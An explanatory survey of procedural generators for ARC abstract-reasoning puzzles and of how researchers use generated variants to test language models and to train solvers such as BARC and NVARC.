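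Hodel also ran the verifiers on the original examples and lists eleven tasks as exceptions. In six, the verifier fails on one original example. In the other five, either the original examples contained bugs or Hodel had slightly changed the rule.

The same person wrote RE-ARC's generators and verifiers, and a verifier can't detect a misreading of a task that is also built into its generator. In task a85d4709 from the first section, RE-ARC widened the rule from single cells to regions. The generator and verifier both use the widened rule, so every wide grid passes the check, whether or not Chollet intended the rule to cover regions.

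Hodel defines the generalized task as whatever pairs the generator can produce and the verifier accepts. A person might therefore think of a valid example that the generator can't produce or that the verifier gets wrong. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any generated one within three guesses, but says this is not guaranteed and reports no test with people.

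### Controlling difficulty

RE-ARC also lets users choose roughly how hard the examples are. The generators control quantities such as the number of rows, colours or objects, the size of the objects, or the distance something has to travel. These are easier to measure than novelty. Hodel notes that novelty is an important part of difficulty but leaves it out because it depends on what the solver has seen before.

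The user sets an interval between 0 and 1, and the generator scales it to the range of each quantity. If a grid can have 1 to 30 rows, the interval [1/3, 1] limits it to 10–30 rows. If there can be two to five objects, the interval [0, 1/2] gives two or three. A researcher could train a model on examples from [0, 0.5] and test it on examples from [0.5, 1] to see whether it could apply the rule to bigger cases.

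Finer steps soon cause problems. A quantity with four possible values can't be split into ten levels, because some levels would have no values. The quantities also constrain each other, since a small grid has no room for many objects, and a grid can't have both the most objects and the largest ones. Hodel therefore suggests that researchers may do better to generate examples first and sort them by difficulty afterwards.

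Hodel provides two measures for sorting. *RNG-Difficulty* is the average of the random numbers that the generator drew within the interval. Hodel calls it heavily flawed, partly because numbers from failed attempts count as well, and partly because the number that sets how many objects there are weighs no more than one that sets the size of a single object. The other measure, *PSO-Difficulty*, looks only at the finished grids:

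PSO = (P/1800 + S/10 + O/P) / 3

*P* is the number of cells in the two grids together, at most 2 × 30 × 30 = 1,800. *S* is the number of colours, at most ten, and *O* is the number of objects, where any connected patch of one colour counts as an object. Two ten-by-ten grids with four colours and six objects have *P* = 200, *S* = 4 and *O* = 6, so the difficulty is (0.111 + 0.4 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.18.

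The formula is a crude measure of difficulty. The reduced rectangle example above, with 72 cells, four colours and seven patches, scores 0.18, the same as the much larger ten-by-ten pair. A pair of one-cell grids in two different colours scores 0.40, more than twice as high, because every cell is its own object and the last term reaches its maximum of 1. Hodel offers both measures mainly as inspiration and advises researchers to design their own for the question they want to answer.

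In about a third of the tasks, all examples have the same number of colours, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model trained on examples with few colours can solve examples with more. In over half of the tasks, the number of colours can take at least six values. Grid size and the number of objects vary more. In almost all tasks, the number of cells can take at least ten values.

### ARC-GEN and the question of how far to widen a rule

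RE-ARC's examples are deliberately more varied than the originals, and some are much easier or harder, which is a drawback for some uses. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) presents a second set of generators for the same 400 tasks. These are intended to be "mimetic", so that their examples follow the limits and conventions of the originals.

ARC-GEN's program for 543a7ed5 keeps the 15-by-15 cyan grid and the three pink rectangles. It gives each rectangle a width and height between 2 and 7 and a position at least one cell from the edge, and it starts again if any of them overlap. Then it tries to cut a rectangular hole in each one, and starts again if the holes have fewer than six cells in total. It paints the holes yellow in the output and cyan in the input. Moffitt found that for most tasks, writing such a program took much less effort than writing one that solves the task, because the author can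 draw the answer first and then hide parts of it. RE-ARC's generators were simple for the same reason.

The program keeps its random choices separate from the drawing, so a person can also enter the positions and sizes by hand. Moffitt used this to check that the generators weren't too narrow. A generator that drew only solid rectangles, for instance, would have been easier to write, but a program that ignored holes would then pass every generated example and fail on the original ones. For each of the 400 tasks, Moffitt found values that make the generator reproduce all the original training and test pairs. Users can also enter values that go beyond the originals, such as eight rectangles on a 28-by-28 grid.

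The check shows that ARC-GEN can generate the original examples, but its random examples may still have different statistics, because the original positions could be very unlikely draws.

Moffitt describes the difference between the two collections in terms of the set *S* of inputs for which a task is defined. RE-ARC uses a larger set that contains *S* and follows a rule that agrees with the original one on *S*. A generator that is too narrow covers only part of *S*. This description treats *S* as known, but Chollet never specified such a set for any task, and Hodel and Moffitt could only infer it from each task's few examples. A detail such as "three pink rectangles on a 15-by-15 grid" might be part of the task or an accident of how its author drew it.

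Moffitt ran other people's solution programs on the generated examples to measure how compatible the collections were. Some of the programs came from BARC, a project in which a language model writes new generators modelled on hand-written ones. BARC's hand-written programs cover 108 of the 400 tasks.

| Examples from | BARC's solution programs pass | RE-ARC's verifiers pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BARC's hand-written generators | 100% (108 of 108 tasks) | 16.25% (65 of 400) |
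| RE-ARC | 3.7% (4 of 108) | 100% (400 of 400) |
| ARC-GEN | 100% (108 of 108) | 100% (400 of 400) |

The 16.25% makes BARC look worse than it is. BARC has no examples for 292 of the 400 tasks, and Moffitt counts those as failures. RE-ARC's verifiers pass 65 of the 108 tasks that BARC does cover, or 60%.

BARC's programs solve all of BARC's and ARC-GEN's examples, but they succeed on RE-ARC's examples in only 4 of 108 tasks (3.7%). Moffitt attributes this to how much RE-ARC varies its grids. BARC's programmers had interpreted the rules more narrowly than Hodel had, and the original examples fit both interpretations.

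ARC-GEN's perfect compatibility scores are less impressive than they look, because a generator can score well by staying close to the original examples. One that only reprinted them would probably score almost as high. Moffitt acknowledges that the earlier projects aimed for diversity and that these figures don't measure it.

Which collection is better depends on the use. Moffitt built ARC-GEN partly for a 2025 Google contest in *code golf*, where programmers compete to write the shortest program that does a job, in this case solving the 400 training tasks. If the organisers had checked entries only on the original examples, contestants could have submitted programs that stored the right outputs. The organisers therefore tested each entry on 100,000 ARC-GEN examples, about 250 per task, which would take far too much code to store. RE-ARC would have been a poor choice for the contest, because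 contestants who had correctly solved the published task could have failed on grids that its examples gave them no reason to expect. A researcher who wants to know how far a model can generalise a rule might prefer RE-ARC because it includes such grids.

Beger and colleagues later used ARC-GEN's examples to test language models, because a solver could not reasonably infer some of RE-ARC's widened rules from the original demonstrations. Programs the models wrote from those demonstrations were right only about 3% of the time on RE-ARC's broader examples. They collected candidate verifiers from RE-ARC and from three top entries in the code-golf contest, and accepted a verifier only if it was right on every original example, on ARC-GEN's 250 or so stored examples and on 50 fresh ones. At least one candidate passed for 394 of the 400 tasks, and they wrote verifiers for the other six themselves.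 Some of the failed candidates implemented a close variant of the rule.

A program can give the correct output on 250 examples and still implement the wrong rule. RE-ARC's verifiers had passed Moffitt's test on all 400 tasks, so if both groups used the same versions, the six gaps must come from the original examples or the fresh ones.

### ARC-TGI and examples that work together

RE-ARC and ARC-GEN both return single pairs. A complete puzzle needs several, and randomly drawn pairs don't always make a good one. In the toy task, the coloured cell can be in any of four places, so three independently drawn demonstrations will all have it in the same place one time in sixteen. The resulting puzzle is unfair even though every pair is correct. If the cell is always at the top left, for example, "fill the grid with the colour of the top-left cell" fits the demonstrations but is wrong for any test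 input that has the coloured cell elsewhere.

*ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht et al., 2026) addresses this problem by generating whole puzzles. Each of its generators has one function that samples an input, another that applies the rule to it, and a third that assembles the demonstrations and tests. The third can impose conditions on the set as a whole and keeps sampling until the set meets them.

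In one of their tasks, 3×3 objects follow one rule and 5×5 objects follow another. The generator includes each size in at least one demonstration, because a solver who saw only small objects could not work out what happens to large ones. As in the original task, it gives the test input a different number of objects than the demonstrations. In other tasks, the conditions forbid colours that appear only in the test.

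A generator that produces whole puzzles can also vary something between puzzles while keeping it constant within each. One ARC task requires stacking coloured segments at the bottom of the grid and aligning them on the right. ARC-TGI's generator for this task picks top or bottom and left or right once per puzzle and uses that choice in every pair. A solver can infer the directions from the demonstrations, so the test input doesn't need to show them. A program that generates each pair separately can't share a choice across pairs, so it has to either use the same directions in every puzzle or show them in every input.

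With every puzzle, the generator produces an explanation in English and a short program that solves the puzzle. It makes the explanation by filling in a template with the puzzle's colours, sizes and directions. ARC-TGI runs the solving program on all the inputs and checks that it reproduces the stored outputs. This is a weaker safeguard than RE-ARC's verifier, because the solving program is the generator's own rule with the puzzle's values filled in. The check can catch a mistake in how the puzzle was put together, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in the rule.

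Lehmann and colleagues rely on people for that. Over 14 months, contributors repeatedly generated sample puzzles, inspected them and corrected the generators. Language models drafted much of the code. Their drafts worked at the first attempt in 40% of cases, rising to 65% after further prompting, and people wrote part of the code in the remaining 35%. This work limits how many tasks the generators cover. ARC-TGI has 461 generators, of which 215 are for ARC-AGI-1 tasks (200 from the training set and 15 from the public evaluation set), 66 for ARC-AGI-2 and 180 for a separate collection called ARC-Mini. In March 2026, Moffitt extended ARC-GEN to cover 500 more tasks, all from ARC-AGI-2.

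| | RE-ARC | ARC-GEN | ARC-TGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks covered | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| One call produces | a pair | a pair | a whole puzzle |
| Variety compared with the originals | as wide as reasonable | about the same | wider, with conditions on the set |
| Main safeguard | separate verifier | reproduces the original pairs | conditions on the set and human review |

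ARC-TGI's conditions depend on what their writers anticipate. A writer who thinks of the two object sizes will make sure both appear, but the program doesn't search for other rules that might fit the demonstrations. Lehmann and colleagues list automatic checks for such ambiguity as future work, along with tests of whether people can solve the puzzles.

Nguyen and Trinh built an automatic check of this kind into their generator, which makes new rules. Each of its puzzles has five demonstrations and one test. The program compares the intended rule with up to eight similar rules from its collection and with every rule that differs from the intended one in a single element. It accepts the puzzle only if each of these alternatives gives a wrong output on at least two of the six pairs. At least one of those errors must then fall on a demonstration, which rules the alternative out. If only one error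 were required, it could fall on the test pair, and the alternative would fit all the demonstrations but still give the wrong answer.

The program also runs twelve simple shortcut methods on each puzzle, such as copying a demonstration's output or always cropping the input, and rejects the puzzle if any of them works. The same methods solved 15.7% of the puzzles from an earlier generator by the same authors. The improved program tried to make a puzzle for each of 18,635 rules and produced one that passed every check for 71% of them.

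Even these checks cover only a finite list of competing rules written in the generator's own language. A person may see a simple rule that the language can't express, and Nguyen and Trinh didn't test whether people could solve the puzzles. They also found no comparable check in the description of RE-ARC, though RE-ARC wasn't designed to assemble puzzles. Researchers do find errors when they review generated puzzles by hand. *ConceptARC at Scale* reports reviewing all 1,600 puzzles from its generator of new rules and correcting the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations.

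### Four hundred rules

None of the three collections generates new rules. RE-ARC's pairs all follow the 400 rules of the training tasks, or Hodel's wider versions of them. ARC-TGI comes closest, because stacking at the top left is arguably a different rule from stacking at the bottom right. But these variants differ only in settings written into the generator in advance, and someone who understands one will understand the others almost immediately.

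A typical experiment with RE-ARC would train a separate model on each task with a fixed number of examples and measure how well it handles further examples of the same task. Hodel considered this kind of generalization less relevant. He hoped that such experiments would show which learning methods need the fewest examples and whether it helps to start with easy ones. But he thought it implausible that they could directly support strong conclusions about which methods are suited to solving ARC itself, where each new task has a rule the solver hasn't practised.

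A person also has to solve a task before writing a generator for it. Hodel, Moffitt and the ARC-TGI contributors all started from published tasks, which they could study for as long as they liked. Nobody outside ARC Prize can study the hidden tasks this way.

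## Testing models on generated variants of known tasks

An ARC score usually depends on one test input per task, and the answers to the public tasks are on the internet. A solver that had memorized the answer to the toy task, four 8s, would pass the original test but fail if the coloured cell were changed to a 5. With a generator, researchers can create that second test and as many others as they want. This is especially useful for ARC-AGI-1 because OpenAI and Anthropic have each reportedly trained at least one model (o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, respectively) on its public training tasks.

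### Ten test inputs instead of one

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, each of the 1,600 generated puzzles has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best of eight open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the inputs correctly. It got at least one input right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had solved either all or none of the inputs in each puzzle, both figures would be 63%. If it had had the same independent chance of error on every input, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have applied some rules reliably and many others only some of the time.

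Faulty puzzles could produce a similar pattern, but the models between them solved all ten inputs in 69% of the puzzles, three times as many as Qwen3.5-27B solved completely on its own.

Lehmann and colleagues found the same unevenness with puzzles from ARC-TGI. They drew 50 from each of 200 generators, left out about 400 that were too long, and gave the rest to eleven open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude solved 50% and the best open model, Qwen3-30B, solved 21%. Qwen3-30B solved at least one puzzle from 148 of the generators but scored above 80% on only 16. On a test with one puzzle per generator, Qwen3-30B would get about the same score with each new draw, but the tasks it solved would change considerably.

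The generated puzzles also seem to keep the difficulty of the originals. Qwen3-30B solved none of the puzzles from 52 generators, and it also failed the original task for 49 of these.

### Other uses of the same rule

Beger and colleagues built PotARCin to find out whether a model that produces the right output grid can also do other things with the rule. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term that Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced for correct answers that give a false appearance of understanding. PotARCin has five exercises, all based on a task's original demonstrations:

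- **Definition.** The model writes a Python program for the rule. The program has to be right on the original pairs and about 300 generated ones.
- **Classification.** The model judges whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, and has to get all five right.
- **Constrained Generation.** The model invents a new pair. For the toy task, it could put a 3 at the top right and fill the output with 3s.
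- **Editing.** The model repairs a pair that breaks the rule, within a limit on how many cells it may change.
- **Inversion.** The model gets an output grid and has to find an input that leads to it. For four 7s, a single 7 in any cell would do.

Beger and colleagues ran five models on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, twice each and at low reasoning effort. Each exercise had a separate conversation. Generators supplied the new pairs, and verifiers checked most of the answers. Some of the wrong pairs for Classification were mistakes people made on the original tasks, and others came from verifiers that the researchers deliberately broke.

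| Model | Original test | All five exercises | Expected if the five were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The scores fall by 25 to 52 points, and the models' ranking changes. Kimi K2.5 is last on the original test but about level with Claude on the five exercises.

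Much of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass all five exercises. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than independence predicts, mainly because an easy task tends to be easy in every exercise. Beger and colleagues report no human scores on the five exercises, so nobody knows how far people's scores would fall. More reasoning would probably help the models, since Claude's score dropped from 38% to 22% when it had no thinking budget.

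In a follow-up experiment, Beger and colleagues chose 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five exercises, leaving out those with trivial rules, and tested it on ten new versions of the exercises. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 tasks, but its programs were still correct after up to 10,000 additional examples. It had written down the correct rule for all 20 tasks and still made mistakes when it had to apply the rule without the program.

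These mistakes look more like unreliability than a missing skill. One attempt at each of the five exercises exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while five attempts at a single exercise exposed one in 20.2%. Beger and colleagues conclude that testing several uses of a rule finds more failures than testing one use repeatedly. But without Constrained Generation, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%, so there is little evidence that GPT-5.4 could use a rule in one way and not in another.

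They also report that models often contradict their own programs. When a model's program passed all the original examples but its answer in another exercise was wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. The model also couldn't see its program during the other exercises, so it may have inferred the rule in one conversation and missed it in the next. The 21% may be more interesting, because in those cases the model seems to have followed a consistent rule that fits the published examples but differs from the intended one.

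### The intended rule or one that happens to work

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a larger team from the same research group, looked for such rules directly in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a hand-made collection of simple ARC-like tasks, and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that were wrong.

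With the grids as text, o3 got 76% of the outputs right and human participants got 73%. But for about 27% of o3's correct outputs, the rule it stated was wrong or not the intended one. This share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

In one task, the output is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by code number and take the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. A generator that shuffled the colours would expose this shortcut without anyone reading the model's explanation.

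Testing on generated variants can only expose shortcuts that fail on the generated inputs. For example, inputs with a single coloured cell would not reveal a solver that used the toy task's alternative rule, "fill the grid with the largest number".

The human comparison has some weaknesses. People saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and the researchers didn't test whether people would also use number patterns if shown numbers. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct outputs.

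A simpler experiment suggests that the number codes do matter. The team replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the public evaluation tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every rule intact, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The team takes this as a sign that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits. The experiment can't rule out that the symbols are harder for a language model to process for unrelated reasons.

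A model can also fail a variant even after finding the rule. When o3 was given the ConceptARC grids as pictures, it produced the right output for 29% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40%. Models often got the size of a grid in a picture wrong.

### High scores from practice on one rule

A generator can supply unlimited training examples as well as test instances. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of experiment Hodel had suggested for RE-ARC. They trained a separate small network for each of the 400 training tasks, using a million RE-ARC examples per task, and tested it on 1,000 others. Their best design solved 75% of all test instances, and at least 95% of the instances for more than half of the tasks.

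This took some engineering. A standard image network trained on the same data solved only 18%, and often failed because it got the size of the output grid wrong. But each of these networks learned one rule from a million examples, rather than inferring it from a few demonstrations, and would have needed new training for any other task.

Far fewer examples can be enough to raise a score sharply. *ConceptARC at Scale* reports results for a network with 18 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on the puzzles' own demonstrations. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test inputs in 2% of the puzzles. Increasing that to 24 examples raised its score to 58%, which put it ahead of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger language model that scored 23% when given three.

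*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) found that training on generated puzzles can carry over poorly to tasks with different rules. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on puzzles from ARC-TGI's generators. It reached 54.4% on fresh puzzles from the same generators, but at most 3.5% on the original ARC-AGI evaluation tasks. Those tasks are also harder, so the different rules don't explain the whole gap.

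Another of their experiments changed the size of the grids but not the rules. After training on grids of up to 15 by 15, the model solved 68.5% of fresh puzzles of that size and 24.3% of larger ones. After training on large grids, it solved 65% of large puzzles and 51.4% of small ones. Larger grids make longer inputs for a language model, which may partly explain the low score on larger puzzles. Whatever the cause, a high score on generated variants may hold only for the range of sizes the generator was set to produce.

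### Remembered rules and new ones

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested familiar and new rules side by side. Its main stream consists of 200 RE-ARC instances, eight from each of 25 training tasks. Each instance has a new input, and a task often reappears after a long gap. For every instance, the solver can submit an answer or request a demonstration. Each wrong answer or demonstration carries a one-point penalty, with at most eight of each, and failing the instance carries the full 16-point penalty. The scoring follows Chollet's 2019 proposal.

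After the stream, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 instances each. The first has four new instances of each of the 25 tasks. The researchers call this a test of memorization, but stored answers don't help with new instances, so the system must have kept the rule or some demonstrations. The second tests generalization on 100 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks that never appeared in the stream. The results below show how much less feedback a system needed than the same system without any memory of earlier instances.

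The methods differ in what the system keeps. Some keep the demonstrations or a working program for each task. Others rely on a *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The last method changes the weights of the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by training it to imitate the replies of a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the system keeps | Qwen, seen tasks | Qwen, new tasks | GLM, seen tasks | GLM, new tasks |
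| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| One program per task | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Notes in the harness | −1% | −1% | 12% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert instructions | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

The program method is the clearest example of a system doing well on variants without getting better at anything else. With GLM, it cut the cost of tasks from the stream by 81% and the cost of new tasks by 5%, which is within the margin of error.

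Notes did poorly partly because of how the harness presented them. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time, selected without information about which task came next. GLM therefore saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 times a task returned. Over three runs, GLM's own notes saved an average of 25% on seen tasks, still less than storing the demonstrations. Instructions to write, check and reuse a program for each task largely solved the problem for GLM. For Qwen, they helped only when GLM wrote the notes, and this combination saved 34% on seen tasks. None of these changes brought a measurable saving on new tasks.

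Training the weights raised the number of new tasks Qwen solved from 18 to between 47 and 52 out of 100. Lenton and colleagues note that part of this gain came from learning to use the harness, because the untrained model had solved 31 without it. The rest didn't necessarily come from practice on the 25 tasks, because Qwen was trained to copy a stronger model and may have picked up some of that model's information about ARC. Training on 50 tasks raised the saving on new tasks from 29% to 40%, but training on 100 didn't raise it further.

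The 100 test tasks were new to the stream, but they have been public since 2019, and either model's original training data could have included them. Lenton and colleagues therefore keep 50 other rules private to verify outside submissions. AI agents wrote these rules and other models tested their difficulty, but no person has tried to solve them.

Beger and colleagues instead made P-ARC, a set of 50 new handmade tasks, and kept a task only if at least one team member other than its author could solve it. On the original test format, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had scored within five points of each other on the public tasks. On P-ARC, Claude scored 64%, Gemini 45% and GPT-5.4 31%. None of the five models passed all five exercises on more than 8% of the new tasks.

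The team thinks P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1, so the lower scores don't measure the effect of new rules alone. Claude also used about twice as many tokens on P-ARC as the other two models. But all three models were given the same tasks, and Claude's 33-point lead over GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance, even with only 50 tasks. Results on the generated variants didn't predict this lead, since GPT-5.4 scored nine points higher than Claude on the five exercises for the public tasks.

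## Training solvers on synthetic ARC-like tasks

Training a solver for the hidden tasks requires many rules beyond the 400 in RE-ARC. In 2024 researchers began using language models to write new rules. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the highest-scoring competition programs of both 2024 and 2025 were trained on generated tasks.

### From 100 seeds to 400,000 tasks

BARC, whose hand-written programs Moffitt compared with RE-ARC, is the best-documented early example. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues chose 100 of the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and wrote a Python program for each, which they call a *seed*. Each seed contains a comment that explains the rule in English, a function that turns an input grid into its output, and a function that generates random input grids.

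A language model then makes new tasks from the seeds. Given the English comments of several seeds, it writes a new description that recombines or changes their ideas. For example, if one seed is the toy task from the first section ("find the one coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour") and another makes every object fall to the bottom edge, the new description might be "let every object fall, then give them all the colour of the smallest one". Next, the software looks up seeds with similar descriptions and prompts the model to write code for the new rule, with those seeds as examples. When the code runs, the new input function generates several input grids and the new rule function computes their outputs.

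Li, Hu and colleagues had the model write code because language models are bad at drawing complicated grids exactly. Using code also ensures that the same rule turns every input into its output, but the rule may not match the description, and a person may not be able to infer it.

BARC and the 2025 competition winner, NVARC, filtered their tasks lightly. Nguyen and Trinh list code execution as the check for both, and they found no report that either project tested whether two programs compute different rules or whether a task's examples determine its rule. In Nguyen and Trinh's own generator, 39% of the candidate rules duplicated another, so BARC's hundreds of thousands of tasks may contain considerably fewer distinct rules.

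### Writing a program or drawing the grid

Li, Hu and colleagues used the synthetic tasks to train two versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. One version learned *induction*, which means reading the demonstrations and writing a Python program for the rule. The other learned *transduction*, which means writing the output grid without stating a rule.

The combined solver tries programs first because it can check them against the demonstrations. It samples thousands of programs and keeps those that reproduce every demonstration. If none does, it uses the grid that the other model predicts directly, which it can't check this way. About 9% of the programs that passed the check still gave a wrong answer on the test input.

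The two models had the same starting point and the same training tasks, but one usually failed the tasks that the other solved. This held when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points. Writing programs worked better for counting and for combining several steps, while drawing the output directly worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

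### What more synthetic data added

The researchers varied the number of seeds and the number of generated tasks separately. Accuracy kept rising with more generated tasks but soon levelled off with more seeds. Their explanation is that each seed introduces a few concepts, and a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones.

They later wrote 60 more seeds for training tasks that the models still found hard, and generated 200,000 tasks from all 160 seeds. They also built a larger collection of 400,000 by adding the tasks from their earlier experiments and 100,000 RE-ARC examples. The scores below are for the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, before any training on the test tasks.

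| Synthetic tasks | Who wrote the descriptions | Programs | Direct drawing | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 | GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000 | GPT-4 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% |
| 400,000 | mixed sources | 38.0% | 29.1% | not reported |

The scores for programs exaggerate the effect of the data, because the solver also sampled more programs per task in the later rows: 2,048 in the first two, 10,000 in the third and 20,000 in the last. The scores for direct drawing don't have this problem, and they nearly doubled between the second row and the last. With the same number of tasks, descriptions from the stronger GPT-4 also raised the combined score by seven points.

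The full system, which added test-time training and a form of voting, solved 56.75% of the public tasks. The average person solved 60.2% and the best person 97.8%. The full system needed more computing power than the competition's hardware could provide, so the team entered a smaller version that sampled only a few hundred programs and left out test-time training. It scored 36.5% on the public tasks and 19% on the private ones. As with icecuber, the gap is hard to interpret because the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were probably harder.

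### Test-time training and voting

All of this training happens before the solver sees a test task, but *test-time training* adds a short round on the test task itself. Each demonstration includes its output, so the solver can use it as a practice question. Three examples are too few to train on directly, so the solver first makes many altered copies of them.

Nguyen and Trinh describe how NVARC does this. It makes 128 copies of a task's demonstrations, each with one of eight rotations and reflections (counting "no change" as one) and one of 16 recolourings. It then trains a small set of additional weights on these copies and discards those weights before the next task. The rotations that Hodel avoided do no harm here, because NVARC rotates all of a task's pairs the same way. If objects fall to the bottom edge in the original, they fall to the same side in every pair of a copy rotated by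 a quarter turn, so the copy still has a consistent rule.

After this training, NVARC processes each test input in 16 altered versions. For each version, it writes answers cell by cell and keeps every partial answer whose total probability stays above 20%. At most four answers can survive per version, since the probabilities of all possible grids add up to at most 1. To pass this threshold, a ten-by-ten grid needs an average probability of about 98.4% per cell.

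NVARC then turns the answers back to the original orientation and colours and ranks them:

score = number of times the search found the answer − average surprise

The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer, averaged over eight new versions of the task. If the search finds answer A 12 times with an average surprise of 0.5, and answer B three times with an average surprise of 2, A scores 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 and B scores 3 − 2 = 1. NVARC submits the two highest-ranked answers. The method works because the model should reach the correct answer whichever version of the task it is given, while its mistakes tend to vary between versions.

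These steps contribute a large part of the final score. In BARC, test-time training raised the score for direct drawing from 29.1% to 39.3%, and ranking answers over altered copies raised it to 43.0%. NVARC's model scored 10.4% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 when Nguyen and Trinh ran it once without test-time training or search and had a second model choose between its answers. The full procedure averaged 29.0%.

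The approach is also slow. Test-time training alone takes between 3 and 15 minutes per task, and the competition's limits leave an average of 12 minutes of processor time for each of the 240 hidden tasks.

### NVARC and the value of its synthetic tasks

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA created NVARC. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 104,539 tasks, about 90% of them synthetic. Altered copies of these tasks brought the total to 3.26 million training examples, or about 31 per task.

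Language models wrote both the tasks and their code. NVIDIA describes a pipeline that broke tasks down into concepts, generated new tasks in stages and used progressively stronger open models. Models that reason at length were too slow for the competition's time limit in 2025, so the team aimed to do all the complex reasoning in advance by using them to make training material for a small, fast model.

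*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's technical report on the 2025 competition, records that NVARC won with 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. According to ARC Prize, NVARC's program cost about 20 cents per task to run.

It is hard to tell how much of the 24% came from the synthetic tasks. Sorokin and Puget's *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* lists the generation pipeline as one of three main components, along with improved versions of the ARChitects' 2024 program and of a tiny recursive model. Comparing NVARC with the ARChitects, whom it beat by 7.5 points, doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks either, because the ARChitects had switched to a different kind of model by 2025.

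Nguyen and Trinh offer indirect evidence. They continued training NVARC's released model, in some runs on real tasks only and in others on both real and synthetic tasks, and tested the resulting models on the semi-private set.

| Further training | Runs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 29.0% |
| Real public tasks only | 22 | 31.7% |
| Synthetic tasks included (six saved models) | 1 each | 26.5% to 29.3% |

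The scores of identical programs vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so any single low score might be bad luck. It is less likely that all six would fall below the real-task average by chance. One of the six had trained on almost 96,000 synthetic tasks.

In another of these experiments, the model trained on 36,000 tasks generated by only 72 programs, along with 1,090 real tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks from the same programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but this improvement did not transfer to a sample of 47 real evaluation tasks, where it answered 9 correctly before training and 8 after.

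The synthetic tasks differed from real ones in ways that probably mattered. In Nguyen and Trinh's largest collection, the output grid has the same height and width as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Their filter against shortcuts also removed cropping tasks, which real ARC authors write quite often. Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks include a legend that assigns meanings to symbols, and the kind of legend is different in each one, whereas the synthetic tasks all use the same strip of colours at the border, so a model has to learn to read only one kind.

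These experiments tested the effect of giving more synthetic tasks, of a different kind, to a model that had already trained on some 94,000, so they don't show that NVARC's own synthetic tasks were useless. The real tasks also had an advantage because they included the 120 public evaluation tasks, which the Foundation made to match the hidden ones in difficulty.

### Solvers without synthetic tasks

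Several solvers have trained on no synthetic tasks. The *Tiny Recursive Model* of 2025 has 7 million parameters and improves its answer by applying the same network to it repeatedly. It was trained on ARC tasks and altered copies of them, with no earlier training on text. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reached about the same level with an ordinary small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Vakde trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the public training tasks and the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden. Each task has its own learned label, so that the network can learn many rules at once and reuse what they have in common.

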